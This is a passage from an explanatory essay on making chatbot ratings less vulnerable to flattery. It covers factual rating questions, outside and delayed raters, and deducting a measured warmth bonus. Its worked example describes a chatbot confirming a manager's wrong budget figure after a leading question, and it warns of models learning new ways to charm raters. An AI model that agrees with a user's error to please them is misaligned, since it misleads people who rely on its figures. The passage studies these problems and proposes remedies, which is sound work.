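The simplest change to ratings is to ask raters about a fact they can check, such as whether every figure in a summary matches the spreadsheet. Overall satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing a car found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. But a factual question helps only if raters actually check the answer, and much of what people ask chatbots has no known correct answer to check against.

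A developer can also have someone outside the conversation do the rating. An outsider has received no apology and has no relationship with the chatbot to protect. The case for using outsiders to avoid polite ratings is weak, because Heyselaar's repeat of the 1999 experiment found no effect. Outsiders may still judge personal advice more fairly, but they know less about what the user needed.

Delaying the rating gives people time to find out whether the advice worked. Sharma and colleagues found that ratings were lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, which is consistent with this idea. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a related method in which raters saw a simulated outcome of the advice before judging it. In tasks such as shopping and choosing a course, models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones. A real delay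 would be harder to arrange because many users would never return to rate the advice. Some errors would also still be undiscovered at the time of rating.

The last option is to estimate how much social appeal adds to a rating and subtract it. The developer could show raters pairs of answers with the same content, one warm and one neutral, and measure how often they choose the warm one. The developer could then convert that share into points with the usual rating formula and deduct them from warm answers during training. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, already corrects its rankings for length and formatting in a similar way.

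Using such a correction in training is riskier than using it to adjust a ranking. Warmth is part of a good answer to someone recently bereaved, and a fixed deduction would penalise it. The developer would need to estimate the correction separately for different kinds of request, and keep checking that the model had not learned another way to charm raters.

### One budget summary, handled two ways

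Suppose a company calls its chatbot Sam and lists it on the organisation chart. A manager has it summarise a 12-line budget, and the summary gives travel as £48,000 when the spreadsheet has £84,000. The manager thinks the figure looks low but writes, "We think £48,000 is right for travel, don't we? Great work as always." The praise probably matters little, but "we think" invites agreement, and the chatbot confirms the figure. The manager treats the summary as Sam's work, signs it and clicks thumbs-up. If the developer trains the chatbot on that click, the training rewards both the wrong number and the friendly confirmation.

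Using the better-supported remedies, the manager writes down the largest figures from the spreadsheet before opening the summary, and then notices that the summary's travel total does not match. The manager pastes the spreadsheet into a new conversation and asks, "What is the travel total, and which rows does it come from?" The chatbot gives £84,000 and lists the rows. The manager checks them, corrects the summary and signs it as the person responsible. The rating form has a question about whether every figure matched, and the manager answers that travel did not. Thanking the chatbot would do no harm, because the form has no question about how pleasant it was.

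The second exchange is colder, but that hardly matters when the subject is a budget. A colder tone doesn't have to make the answers worse, since the models trained to be cold in the Oxford study were mostly about as accurate as the originals or more accurate. Dubois and colleagues suggest letting people opt out of such measures in conversations where they want reassurance.

The larger drawback is time. Checking all 12 lines at 30 seconds each would take the manager six minutes per summary, or ten hours for 100 summaries. If one summary in ten contained an error, each error found would take at least an hour of checking. An hour is little time to spend catching a £36,000 error in a budget that someone is about to approve, but a lot to spend on a typo in the notes for a team lunch.
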